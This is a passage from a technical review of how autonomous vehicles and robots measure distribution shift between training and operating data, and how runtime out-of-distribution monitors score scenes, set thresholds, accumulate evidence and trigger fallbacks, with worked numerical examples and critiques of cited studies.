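### Distances between cumulative distributions

Comparing data by category ignores the order of values. For a quantity such as speed or water depth, engineers can instead plot a cumulative distribution, which gives the share of scenes at or below each value, and measure how far apart the training and operating curves are. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the curves. The Cramér-von Mises distance adds up the squared gaps, and the Anderson-Darling distance gives extra weight to gaps at the extremes. The Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the area between the curves.

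Suppose 1% of training scenes and 5% of operating scenes have water on the road, all of it 5 cm deep. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is 0.04. The Wasserstein distance, which is the area between them, is 0.2 cm. If the water were 15 cm deep in the operating scenes but still 5 cm in training, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would rise only to 0.05, while the Wasserstein distance would more than triple, to 0.7 cm. The Wasserstein distance therefore reflects how far conditions have moved, but its value depends on the units and can't be compared between depth and speed.

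SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses these distances to judge whether a classifier's inputs still resemble its training data. During training, it stores the cumulative distribution of each input feature for each class. On the road, it collects a buffer of inputs, groups them by the class the model assigned, and measures their distance from the stored distributions. If the distance is below a threshold, the system uses the model's output. If it is slightly above, the system can collect more data, and if it is far above, the system can hand over to a person.

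The original work left open how large the buffer and the threshold should be. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) tried to determine both in *Keep your Distance*, using a simple classifier trained on simulated driving in three styles, from safe to dangerous. Inputs that the classifier got wrong had a mean Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.083 from the training data, compared with 0.019 for those it got right. This supports the idea, but the test of the alarm was easy because it compared batches in which the classifier got every frame wrong with batches in which it got 80% right, and left out the cases in between. The trade-off between detections and false alarms was much worse for the dangerous driving style.

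Researchers have since extended SafeML to time series and regression. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) notes that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites it. Thresholds are still a weak point, according to *Q-SafeML* (2025).

Comparing one feature at a time misses differences in how features combine. The fleet and training data can have identical distributions of rainfall and of time of day even if only the fleet data include rainy nights.

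### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings can capture such combinations because each one describes a whole scene. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings through a similarity function, or kernel, *k*, which is near 1 for scenes that lie close together and near 0 for scenes far apart. With *x* and *x*′ drawn from training and *y* and *y*′ from operation,

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*).

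If the collections match, scenes are as similar across them as within them, and MMD is zero. The engineer has to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a poor choice can hide real differences. MMD is also insensitive to rare conditions. If similarity were 1 between scenes that share one of the three weather conditions and 0 between all others, MMD² in the standing-water example would be 0.067, and standing water would contribute 2% of it.

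Another approach is to train a classifier to predict which collection a scene came from. If it does no better than chance on scenes held back from training, it has found no difference between the collections. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to road-test data, including about 177,000 clips of other road users cutting in front of the car. The driving software was the same throughout. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time when distinguishing one week from another in the same region, and 66.5% when distinguishing one region from another.

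With equal numbers of examples from each collection, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ + ½ × the total variation distance. A real classifier may be less accurate, so these accuracies give lower limits on the distance, 0.067 between weeks and 0.330 between regions. The data evidently change much more from one city to another than from one week to another.

Lu and colleagues then looked for neighbourhoods of embeddings where one week dominated. They found more U-turns on changed test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes that made the cars slow down. Unlike a divergence, this list gives a safety engineer something to act on. But they don't run the search when accuracy is well above 60%, because almost every neighbourhood then differs, so it would not have helped to compare regions. The search was also fragile, and found no such neighbourhoods when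 the embeddings had 128 numbers instead of 64.

They compared road tests with each other, not with a training set. Training data may include simulated clips and footage from older cameras, so an image-based classifier could score highly just by recognising the camera. Rare conditions would still barely affect the score. If the only difference were that closed level crossings made up 0.1% of operation and none of training, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.05% of the time.

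### What significance tests get wrong

A two-sample test gives the probability, called the *p*-value, that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both collections came from the same source. The *p*-value depends heavily on the number of samples. Suppose the training shares are again 80%, 19% and 1%, and a fleet sample has 80.5%, 18.5% and 1%. This difference is too small to matter in practice, but it becomes significant in a chi-squared test at the usual 5% level once the sample reaches about 37,000 clips. Stefani and colleagues had this problem with their 1.97 million rows, where the test rejected even a variable that matched its target almost perfectly.

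Small samples mislead in the other direction, because they can miss conditions that the fleet does encounter. If standing water is present during 5% of operation, 30 independent clips will show none about 21% of the time.

A tiny *p*-value is also a poor measure of the size of a difference. Lu and colleagues created one moderate shift and one large shift in synthetic data. Their MMD test gave both a *p*-value of 0.016, because it shuffled the data 60 to 80 times, too few to produce a much lower value. The classifier's accuracy was 53.1% for the moderate shift and 64.9% for the large one.

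Correlated frames carry less information than the same number of independent frames. Farhad and colleagues calculated that they needed 91 samples and collected 120, which is four seconds of driving at 30 frames a second. Their calculation assumes independent samples, but if the average correlation between those frames is 0.95, all 120 carry about as much information as one independent frame.

Engineers can reduce the problem by resampling whole trips instead of frames. Even trips aren't fully independent, since cars in the same city drive through the same storms, and a week of data covers only seven days of weather, however large the fleet. A useful baseline is the distance between data from ordinary weeks, or between two halves of the training set split by trip. If data from a new city differ from the training data by no more than this baseline, the city is probably not unusual, at least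 for common conditions.

### Why developers distort the proportions on purpose

A training set with the same proportions as real driving would consist mostly of uneventful driving, so developers oversample rare and dangerous events. A mismatch in proportions between the training data and fleet data is therefore not in itself a fault. A type of event that makes up a small share of the training set may also have enough examples, since 1% of ten million clips is 100,000 clips.

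A developer might deliberately collect far more wet driving, so that the training set is 40% clear, 40% rain and 20% standing water. The mix of conditions in operation is the same as before. For the last row of the table, each condition's share of operation is multiplied by an invented risk weight per clip (1 for clear, 2 for rain and 20 for standing water), and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

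| | Original training set | Oversampled training set |
|---|---|---|
| Standing water in training | 1% | 20% |
| KL divergence of operation from training | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Total variation distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence with operation weighted by risk | 1.49 | 0.14 |

The ordinary measures don't distinguish between these two training sets, though one has a fifth of the share of standing water seen in operation and the other has four times that share. With the weights applied, standing water accounts for 43% of operation, and the original training set appears to be a very poor match. This result depends mostly on the weights, so developers should record where they came from and try others. They should also keep the unweighted shares, because a low risk weight can hide a common problem.

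Developers can correct for uneven proportions afterwards by reweighting clips. Lu and colleagues reweighted clips from one period to estimate how often uncomfortable driving would occur in two later periods, and came within 1% of the true rates. Reweighting can't correct for a condition that has no clips, which is another reason to check for missing conditions separately.

### An interval instead of a single number

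All these calculations treat the operating shares as known, but a fleet new to a city may have only a few clips of many combinations. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) propose a method that compares a scenario suite (a set of structured scenarios for training or testing) with the target operating domain and gives the result as a range. They count only conditions inside the ODD, so the comparison would exclude the driver walking along the hard shoulder.

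Engineers start with an expected share *y* for each combination of conditions, which they can take from traffic surveys, weather archives or expert judgement. They also choose a strength *n*₀, which treats that expectation as if it were *n*₀ scenes already observed. After the fleet has recorded *n* scenes, *k* of them in that combination, the estimated share is

(*n*₀ × *y* + *k*) / (*n*₀ + *n*).

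Nobody knows the right strength, so the method uses a low and a high value. Suppose engineers expected 1% standing water and found one case in 20 clips. The estimate is 4.2% with a strength of 5 and 3.0% with 20. With five cases in 100 clips, the range narrows to 4.3–4.8%. The method computes the total variation distance and JS divergence from the suite at both strengths and uses the results to form the interval.

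Attributes also depend on each other. In the worked example, 40% of driving is urban and 30% is in adverse weather. If these were independent, 12% of driving would be both, but the assumed share is 15% because adverse weather is more common on the urban roads. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues represent these dependencies in a network, where weather and speed depend on road type and traffic depends on time of day. Engineers have to supply the dependencies from expert knowledge and past data. If they must assume independence, the researchers advise testing how much that assumption changes the result.

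The example has five attributes with two values each, which gives 32 combinations. Its synthetic suite of 1,600 scenarios deliberately oversamples difficult conditions, such as adverse weather, which is oversampled by a factor of 1.4. With strengths from 5 to 20, the total variation distance was between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and the JS divergence was at most 0.00004. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that the suite is highly representative.

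These distances are too small to be convincing. The published probabilities imply a distance of about 0.11 between the oversampled suite and the expected shares, more than twenty times the top of the interval. The reported distance also grows almost exactly in proportion to *n*₀, as it would if the operating counts had the same mix as the suite. Real data would not match so closely, since even 1,600 independent scenes drawn from the suite's own distribution would typically differ from it by about 0.05. The team describes the example as deliberately simplified and leaves realistic comparisons to later work, so the example shows how the calculation works but doesn't show that the method can recognise a good suite.

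The interval is also too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty about *n*₀. One case of standing water in 20 clips is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, whereas the method's range was 3.0% to 4.2%. The method's statistical model gives a full probability distribution over the operating shares. To include the remaining uncertainty, engineers could draw many sets of shares from that distribution, compute the distance for each, and report the spread.

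## Scoring the current scene while the car drives

A runtime monitor has a fraction of a second to score the current scene, whereas a comparison of whole collections can use a week of fleet data. If the car replans ten times a second, perception, planning and monitoring have to share 100 milliseconds. The monitor takes a signal from the driving system, computes an OOD score, and compares it with a threshold that engineers set beforehand on familiar data. It then combines the result with those from preceding moments, and if there is strong enough evidence that the scene is unfamiliar, the car slows down, stops or requests help.

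The time limit rules out some obvious methods. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) tested a direct comparison on a simulated emergency brake, measuring how far each camera image was, pixel by pixel, from its ten nearest neighbours among 8,160 training images. This took about two seconds per image, but the brake received a new image every 50 milliseconds.

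### Choosing the signal

The monitor can score the current scene using the camera image, an embedding, or the movements of road users. An image-based score may change when a delivery van covered in bright pink advertising appears, even though the car handles it well. A score based on the tracked positions of road users won't change with the van's colour, but it may change when a motorcycle swerves in a way that no training clip contains. Embeddings from the driving network show only the differences that the network has learned to represent.

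Engineers also have to decide whether to build the monitor into the driving network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call a built-in detector a "filter" and a separate algorithm around the model a "wrapper". A filter needs little extra computation, but its performance depends on the driving network. A wrapper is more independent, though engineers often have to design it for one model.

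Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, avoid that restriction by taking embeddings from a separate, general-purpose image network. Their monitor doesn't need access to the inside of the driving software, so it would suit the developer in Heyn and colleagues' interviews whose supplier would not explain its model. The developer would still need the supplier's training images, because the monitor has to learn what they look like.

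### Distances between embeddings

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding *z* lies from the average training embedding *μ*, relative to how much the training embeddings vary in that direction:

*s*(*z*) = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)).

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated numbers have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 across the training set. A scene that differs from the mean by 1 in only the first number gets a distance of 1, while the same difference in only the second gives a distance of 10. The car has to store only *μ* and Σ, so the score is quick to compute.

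The formula works best when the training embeddings form a single bell-shaped cloud. If daytime scenes cluster around −5 on some axis and night scenes around +5, the average is 0. An embedding at 0 gets the lowest possible score, although no training scene is near it.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found another way embeddings break the assumption. The embeddings' lengths, measured from the origin, varied strongly in some image models, and the distance worked much better for some models than for others. Dividing every embedding by its length improved detection consistently across 44 models. They tested image recognition rather than driving, but the correction takes almost no computation, so it seems worth trying.

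A nearest-neighbour score requires no assumption about the shape of the training data. It is the distance from the current embedding to its *k*-th nearest training embedding, or the sum of the *k* smallest distances, so the point between the day and night clusters would correctly get a high score. However, the car has to search the stored training set to compute it. An embedding of 1,024 numbers is about 150 times smaller than one of Cai and Koutsoukos's images, which makes each comparison faster, but a driving company may have millions of scenes to search instead of 8,160.

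Nearest-neighbour scores also tend to make rare scenes look new. If the training set has 10,000 clips of sunny motorways and 50 of closed level crossings, a closed crossing will usually be further from its nearest neighbours than a sunny motorway will, even if 50 clips were enough to learn from. The score can also be no better than the embeddings. Keser and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour baseline on embeddings from a network that labels the parts of a street scene, and its AUROC ranged from 42% to 68% in four tests. The 42% was for synthetic rain and is below the 50% expected from guessing, which means the rainy images tended to score as more familiar than the ordinary ones.

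### Density models

A density model estimates how common each kind of embedding is in the training set and uses −log *p*(*z*) as the score. A Gaussian mixture adds up several bell-shaped clouds:

*p*(*z*) = Σ *π*ₖ *N*(*z*; *μ*ₖ, Σₖ),

where *π*ₖ is the share of the data in cloud *k*. Two clouds would solve the day-and-night problem, though engineers have to choose the number of clouds. A normalizing flow instead learns a reversible function *g* that reshapes the training embeddings into one standard bell-shaped cloud. The density is then

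log *p*(*z*) = log *N*(*g*(*z*); 0, *I*) + log |det *J*(*z*)|,

where *J* contains the derivatives of *g*, and the last term corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *z*.

Keser and colleagues fitted these models to the training images of Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes, and used other Cityscapes images as familiar examples. One of their strongest monitors combined a normalizing flow with Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from text descriptions. The table gives its FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images it missed.

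| Unfamiliar images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road | 16% |
| Objects inserted by an image generator | 2% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% |
| Synthetic rain | 0% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Real snow | 4% |

This monitor scored perfectly on synthetic rain but missed about a third of the real rainy images, so testing it only on synthetic rain would be misleading. Keser and colleagues explain that the synthetic images imitate water on the lens, while the real ones show rain in the scene. The good result for snow may be partly an artefact, because the snowy images come from a different dataset than the familiar ones and the monitor may have detected a different camera or city.

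The choice of density model can matter as much as the embeddings. With Grounding DINO embeddings, replacing the flow with the average similarity to all training images raised the share of inserted objects the monitor missed from 2% to 83%. For real rain, embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, did better than Grounding DINO and missed 22%. Engineers therefore can't assume that the best combination in one test will be the best in others.

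### Scores from a helper network's errors

Some monitors add a network that should work well only on familiar scenes. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image *x* and rebuilds it as *x̂*. Engineers train it on the same images as the driving system, hoping it will rebuild unfamiliar images badly. The score is the squared error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

Some images are harder to rebuild than others, which can make the score misleading. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's ordinary test drives, the score rose because their autoencoder could not reproduce a speed-limit sign. Conversely, an unfamiliar but nearly uniform image, such as dense fog, may be easy to rebuild and so score low.

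Cai and Koutsoukos tried to correct this by using a saliency map to give more weight to errors in the parts of the image that most affect the driving network's output. This reduced the effect of the sign. But if the network wrongly ignores a horse in the road, the saliency map may also give the horse little weight, and the monitor would then miss it too.

Random network distillation uses two networks. Engineers give the target network *g* random settings and freeze it, then train a predictor network *f* to copy its output on familiar data. The score is the remaining difference:

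*s*(*z*) = ‖*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)‖.

The predictor was trained only on familiar embeddings, so it should copy the target less well on unfamiliar ones. If it generalises too well, it will match the target on new scenes and the score will stay low. If it is too small, it will fail on familiar scenes as well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) made the predictor slightly larger than the target for this reason. It used embeddings from the robot's own control network, which made it possible to train the predictor on only 10 to 50 successful runs. The robots stacked blocks and pushed chairs, so the method's false alarm rate on the road could be quite different.

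### Gradient-based scores

Engineers train a network by computing its loss, a number that measures its error, and then the gradient, which shows how to change the network to reduce that loss. A gradient-based score uses the size of the gradient, on the assumption that an unfamiliar scene calls for a larger change than a familiar one.

*Forecasting the Past* applies this to networks that predict how road users will move. The usual loss compares the prediction with what happens next, which a live monitor can't know yet. The method therefore divides the last few seconds of a road user's path in half, and an added network predicts the second half from the first. Since the second half has already happened, the monitor can compute the loss *L* immediately. The score is

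*S* = ‖∇ₕ *L*‖,

where *h* is the input to the last layer of the added network. The original prediction network stays frozen, so its forecasts don't change.

On the Shifts dataset, which includes new cities and weather, this score reached an AUROC of 70.9%, while the plain loss from the same network reached 51.0%. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 56.8%, and an autoencoder's error reached 50.0%. The loss alone may have been almost useless because drivers can also be hard to predict in familiar cities. Computing the gradient over all the network's parameters instead of at the last layer lowered the score's AUROC to 58.7%.

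Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable for a score based on movement, because a car on a straight road in Tel Aviv may move just like one in Moscow.

The results on a second dataset, Argoverse, are more worrying. The team removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data and tested whether the score would detect them. The AUROCs were 71.3%, 70.3% and 79.2%, but the removed manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones. The team suspects that training failed to converge because so much data had been removed. If high scores trigger the alarm, such scenes would pass unnoticed, and engineers without examples of unfamiliar driving would not know to reverse the score.

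The method did much better in a simple driving simulator, where the team scored 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a crash. One second before the crash, the AUROC was 99.9% for merging, 96.1% at an intersection and 95.8% at a roundabout. The autoencoder did equally well on merging but reached only 64.3% at the intersection. The gradient score took 3 to 4 milliseconds per step, so it is unlikely to be too slow to use while the car drives.

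These scores can detect some changes well and miss others. In the tests by Keser and colleagues, GradNorm, another gradient method, had an AUROC of 98% for dense fog and 99% for synthetic rain, but 45% for objects inserted into the image. A single strange object may barely affect the gradient because, unlike fog, it doesn't change the whole image.

### Setting the threshold

To interpret these scores, engineers need to know what values familiar scenes get. They find out by scoring recordings, preferably whole trips, that they did not use to fit the monitor. They then set the threshold according to the share of these held-out scenes they are willing to flag. Hodge and colleagues advise writing such rates into the requirements, because developers can't test a request for "a robust OOD detector".

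A conformal *p*-value shows where one new scene falls among the held-out ones. With *n* held-out scenes, it is

*p* = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1).

If 50 of 2,040 held-out images score at least as high as the new image, *p* is 51/2,041, or 0.025. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever *p* is at most 0.05 will flag no more than 5% of familiar scenes on average.

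This guarantee requires the held-out scenes and the new scene to be exchangeable, which means they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Shuffled images from the same drives roughly meet this requirement, but a new image from a different season does not.

The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over all conditions. If standing water makes up 1% of the held-out scenes, the monitor could flag every one of them and 4% of everything else, and still average about 5%. Engineers who have a coverage record can check the rate for each condition.

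A small held-out set limits how low a false alarm rate engineers can guarantee. If they set the threshold at the highest score from ten successful runs, the next ordinary run still has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. Römer and colleagues used only ten runs for each of their two physical tasks, too few on their own to guarantee a false alarm rate of 1%. The threshold that scored best overall changed over the course of a run, and their guarantee doesn't cover it. With that threshold, their full monitor caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful runs, some of which took place in altered conditions. With one of the guaranteed thresholds, it caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs.

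### Accumulating evidence over time

Judging each moment separately produces too many false alarms. When Römer and colleagues tried this, the monitors flagged most successful runs, so the researchers added up the scores over a short sliding window instead. Adding up all scores since the start of a run also reduced false alarms, but it detected failures much later.

Cai and Koutsoukos accumulate *p*-values with a martingale, which works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the *p*-values will be small. Each one multiplies the stake by *εp*^(*ε*−1), where *ε* is between 0 and 1. With *ε* = 0.5, a *p*-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, while a *p*-value of 0.64 reduces it to 0.625 of what it was. If the scenes are familiar and independent, the *p*-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average multiplier is exactly 1. A large stake is therefore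 evidence of unfamiliar scenes. Nobody knows the best *ε* in advance, so the method averages over all of them:

*M* = ∫₀¹ ∏ *εp*ᵢ^(*ε*−1) d*ε*.

In one version, an autoencoder rebuilds each frame several times with small random variations, which gives several *p*-values per frame. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, then carries the evidence from frame to frame:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln *M*ₜ − *δ*).

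The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*. The constant *δ* makes *S* fall back towards zero during ordinary driving. One of the tested settings used ten rebuilt copies per frame, *δ* = 6 and *τ* = 156. If all ten *p*-values were equal and stayed the same from frame to frame, that setting would give these results at 20 frames a second:

| Each *p*-value | ln *M* | Change in *S* per frame | Time to alarm |
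|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.6 | stays at 0 | never |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | +1.7 | 94 frames (4.7 s) |
| 0.01 | 19.0 | +13.0 | 12 frames (0.6 s) |

A single odd frame does not trigger an alarm. A mildly unusual stretch of road triggers one after several seconds, and a very unusual stretch does so after about half a second.

The betting argument requires new evidence in every round, and consecutive video frames don't provide it. If one frame has a low *p*-value, the next will too because it is almost the same picture, so the gambler wins the same bet repeatedly. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the method, Koutsoukos acknowledges that the stake would keep growing on consecutive frames even when every scene is familiar. Koutsoukos also claims that the rebuilt copies of a frame give independent *p*-values. The 2022 paper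 rightly drops this claim, since all the copies share whatever is odd about the original frame.

A faster version uses a network that places familiar images close to a central point and scores each image by its squared distance from that point. It computes the martingale over a sliding window of 10 to 20 frames. Cai and Koutsoukos found that the correlation between scores fell below 0.1 only for frames more than nine apart, so they chose windows of at least ten frames. But neighbouring frames inside such a window are still strongly correlated. Using only every tenth frame would reduce this correlation, but collecting ten such frames would take at least 4.5 seconds. A car at 90 km/h travels more than 110 metres in that time, which is farther than the distance of about 100 metres to the obstacle in their test.

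Their results suggest that the correlation matters. With a window of 15 frames and a threshold of 13, apparently on the scale of ln *M*, there were two false alarms in the 108 ordinary test drives. If the *p*-values were independent, ln *M* would exceed 13 in fewer than 1 in 440,000 windows. The drives contained roughly 15,000 windows, assuming that each drive lasted about seven seconds like the published example, so even one false alarm would be surprising.

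That is still a low number, and the detector worked well in the tests. In the main settings, it raised zero to two false alarms in the 108 ordinary drives and detected all 92 drives with heavier rain than in training. The average delay was 12 to 24 frames, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, although the paper's text gives it as less than one second. On real recordings, with familiar data from a cloudy motorway and unfamiliar data from a sunny residential area, it raised no false alarms in 50 sequences. It also detected all 105 simulated attacks in which lines painted on the road misled an end-to-end driving network, though only 69 caused a crash.

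Cai and Koutsoukos's results would probably be somewhat worse on new drives, because they searched for settings that met their targets for delay and false alarms. The ordinary test drives add up to only about 13 minutes, so even zero false alarms in that time is compatible with a rate as high as 14 an hour. The autoencoder version took 65 milliseconds with 20 copies per frame, longer than the brake's 50-millisecond cycle. The faster version took about 2.4 milliseconds.

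### How many alarms are real

At 10 frames a second, a car records 36,000 frames an hour, and a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate wrongly flags about 1,800 of them. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is truly novel and the monitor catches 80% of those. It will then catch about 2.9 novel frames an hour, which is 0.16% of all the frames it flags, so almost every alarm is false even though the monitor's detection and false alarm rates look fairly good.

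Requiring three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm prevents far fewer false alarms if flags tend to cluster than if frames are independent. If frames were independent, three ordinary frames in a row would all be flagged with a probability of 0.05³, which gives about 4.5 false alarms an hour. But suppose an ordinary frame that follows a flagged one has a 90% chance of being flagged too. The false flags then come in about 180 runs an hour, and 81% of these last at least three frames. The car would have about 146 separate false alarms an hour, more than thirty times as many as with independent frames.

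Novel frames come in runs as well. If one frame in 10,000 is novel and a novel scene typically lasts three seconds, the car would meet one such scene about every eight hours and have around 1,200 false alarms in that time. Engineers should therefore count alarms per hour on complete drives, because the false alarm rate per frame is a poor measure of what passengers will experience.

Requiring two warning signals before raising an alarm can also reduce false alarms. Römer and colleagues raised an alarm only when the observations looked unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions were also unusually uncertain. When either signal could trigger the alarm, with the same kind of threshold, the monitor caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs, compared with 35% when it required both. Using two signals helps less if they fail together, which might happen if both come from the same network.

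### What the car does after an alarm

The right number of false alarms depends on how much harm each one causes. If only 0.16% of alarms flag a scene that is actually novel, switching to a fallback at every alarm is worthwhile only if a justified switch prevents more than about 625 times the harm that a needless one causes. This calculation favors the fallback because it assumes that every novel scene would have led to trouble, and unfamiliar scenes may not predict bad driving.

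Slowing down is the least disruptive response. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 6 metres from 30 km/h. A lower speed also gives the monitor more frames per metre of road. But with 146 false alarms an hour, a car that slowed for ten seconds each time would do so for about 24 minutes of every hour, and drivers behind would have to react to braking they had no reason to expect.

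Stopping removes more of the car's own energy from a possible collision, but the stopped car may become a hazard itself. If the alarm comes halfway through a left turn, stopping leaves the car in the path of the oncoming motorcycle, and stopping on a level crossing would be even worse. The car therefore needs to find a safe place before it stops, and it may have to do so with the same perception system that has just received unfamiliar input.

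A remote operator can recognise that the strange object is only a van with pink advertising, but this takes time. At 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres each second, so it usually has to slow down or stop while it waits. The connection may also fail, as it did in the simulations that Brettin and colleagues describe. If each alarm took 30 seconds of attention, 146 alarms an hour would need more than one full-time operator per car. At one alarm every ten hours, one operator could in theory serve hundreds of cars, provided that too many didn't raise alarms at once, for example in a snowstorm.

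These drawbacks favour using several thresholds instead of one. A moderately high score could make the car save the clip for later review, which has almost no downside. A higher or more persistent score could make it slow down and contact an operator, and only strong evidence would make it look for a place to stop. Engineers would have to calibrate each threshold separately on whole drives, because a false-alarm rate that is acceptable for saving clips would be too high for stopping.

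## Why large and varied training sets make monitoring harder

Developers add cities, seasons and kinds of traffic to their training data so that the car will encounter fewer unfamiliar situations. Each addition also changes the reference set that an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares with live data. A monitor that worked well for one city may miss many more unfamiliar inputs, or raise many more false alarms, once the developer has added ten more cities. This can happen for several unrelated reasons, some much easier to fix than others.

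### Less looks unfamiliar

Suppose a monitor reduces each scene to one number and scores it by its distance from the training mean, in standard deviations. In city A the numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a scene at 4 scores 4 and almost any threshold will flag it. The developer then adds equally many scenes from city B, where the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is also 1. If engineers fit a single bell curve to all the data, its mean is 4 and its variance is 1 + 4² = 17, which gives a standard deviation of 4.1. The scene at 4 now scores 0, the lowest possible score, although it is still four standard deviations from the mean of either city. The same thing happened to the point between the day and night clusters earlier. An ordinary scene at 0 or 8 scores about 1. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the training scenes, the monitor would accept everything from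 −1.6 to 9.6.

Real datasets can have gaps like this one. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) found that the large collections developers use to pretrain robots consist of separate sub-datasets, each with little variety. The average of such a collection could easily fall where there are no data.

A nearest-neighbour score solves the problem in the two-city example. With 10,000 scenes from each city, the tenth-nearest training scene is about 0.7 away from the scene at 4, but less than 0.01 away for 95% of ordinary scenes. However, as Keser and colleagues point out, the search takes longer as the number of training images grows. An embedding of 1,024 numbers takes up about 4 kilobytes, so ten million embeddings take up 41 gigabytes, and an exact search would have to read all of them ten times a second. Engineers can store a sample of the embeddings instead, but it may leave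 out the rare scenes. They can also use a faster, approximate search, but if it misses the true nearest neighbours, a familiar scene will look new.

Some alarms should disappear when the training set grows. If city B's recordings include plenty of scenes at 4, such a scene is no longer novel and the monitor should accept it. But as novel frames become rarer, a smaller share of the remaining alarms is correct, even though the car is safer. In the earlier example, 0.16% of flagged frames were truly novel. If better training data make novel frames ten times rarer and the monitor stays equally good, that share falls to 0.016%. Switching to the fallback at every flagged frame would then be worthwhile only if a justified switch prevented about 6,250 times as much harm as a needless one causes, up from 625 times.

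### One threshold for many conditions

Suppose the developer has now recorded some closed level crossings, and they make up 1% of the familiar scenes. These crossings differ a lot from one another, so their nearest-neighbour distances are large, spread evenly from 4 to 6. The distances for all other familiar scenes are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. Then a ladder falls off a van on a sunny motorway. That scene has a distance of 3, twice the largest distance for any familiar scene other than the crossings.

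| Threshold | Closed crossings flagged | Other familiar scenes flagged | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46 everywhere | 100% | 4% | flagged |
| 5.9 everywhere | 5% | 0% | missed |
| 5.9 at closed crossings, 1.45 elsewhere | 5% | 5% | flagged |

As with standing water earlier, a monitor can have an overall false alarm rate of 5% and still raise a false alarm at every closed crossing. If the threshold is high enough to stop those alarms, the monitor misses the ladder, so avoiding both errors requires separate thresholds.

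Variety makes monitoring harder because each condition makes up a smaller share of the data, so false alarms in any one condition have less effect on the overall rate. In a training set with 100 equally common conditions, a monitor could flag five of them every time and the other 95 never, and its overall false alarm rate would still be 5%.

### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination

Driving on the left is normal in London, but a car on the left in Paris is usually going the wrong way. If the reference set includes training data from both cities, a scene with a wrong-way car in Paris may lie close to ordinary London scenes, unless the embedding strongly reflects which city the car is in. A monitor using only Paris data would be more likely to detect the wrong-way car.

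The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of attribute values. In the earlier example, six attributes with four values each give 4,096 combinations, which could in principle all fit in 100,000 clips. If the developer doubles the number of values per attribute to eight, there are 262,144 combinations, and the same number of clips can contain at most 38% of them. The training set may therefore include every individual value but lack most of the combinations.

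*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In some of the simulated tasks, the robot had to combine two objects from the public fine-tuning dataset in a new way, for example by putting a carrot on a sponge. One version of the model π0 had a success rate of 39.6% on these tasks, compared with 47.6% on the original tasks. Another version had a success rate of 60.8%, compared with 68.1%.

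These drops are fairly small, and some of the new tasks may have been harder. An alarm at every new combination would have interrupted many runs that were going to succeed. For a car, it would be more useful to flag the combinations that change what the car should do, such as those where traffic drives on the other side of the road, but the distance between embeddings doesn't distinguish them from other new combinations.

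### Pretraining data that nobody can inspect

Fang and colleagues also wanted to test the robots on objects they had never seen. They couldn't audit the proprietary data behind π0, so they checked the objects against the fine-tuning dataset only. They argue that users mostly care whether a model can handle things missing from their own data. A carmaker that builds on a supplier's network, or any developer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model without access to its training data, would have to limit its monitor in the same way.

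Their results show why a monitor with such a partial reference set would make mistakes. When the robot had to pick up an object missing from the fine-tuning data, the version of π0 that started from the proprietary pretraining succeeded in 49.3% of runs, slightly more than on the original tasks, so an alarm about the object would have been needless. When the robot had to put something on top of an object missing from those data, the success rate fell to 24.4%, and an alarm would have been useful. In both cases the monitor would have detected an object absent from its reference set.

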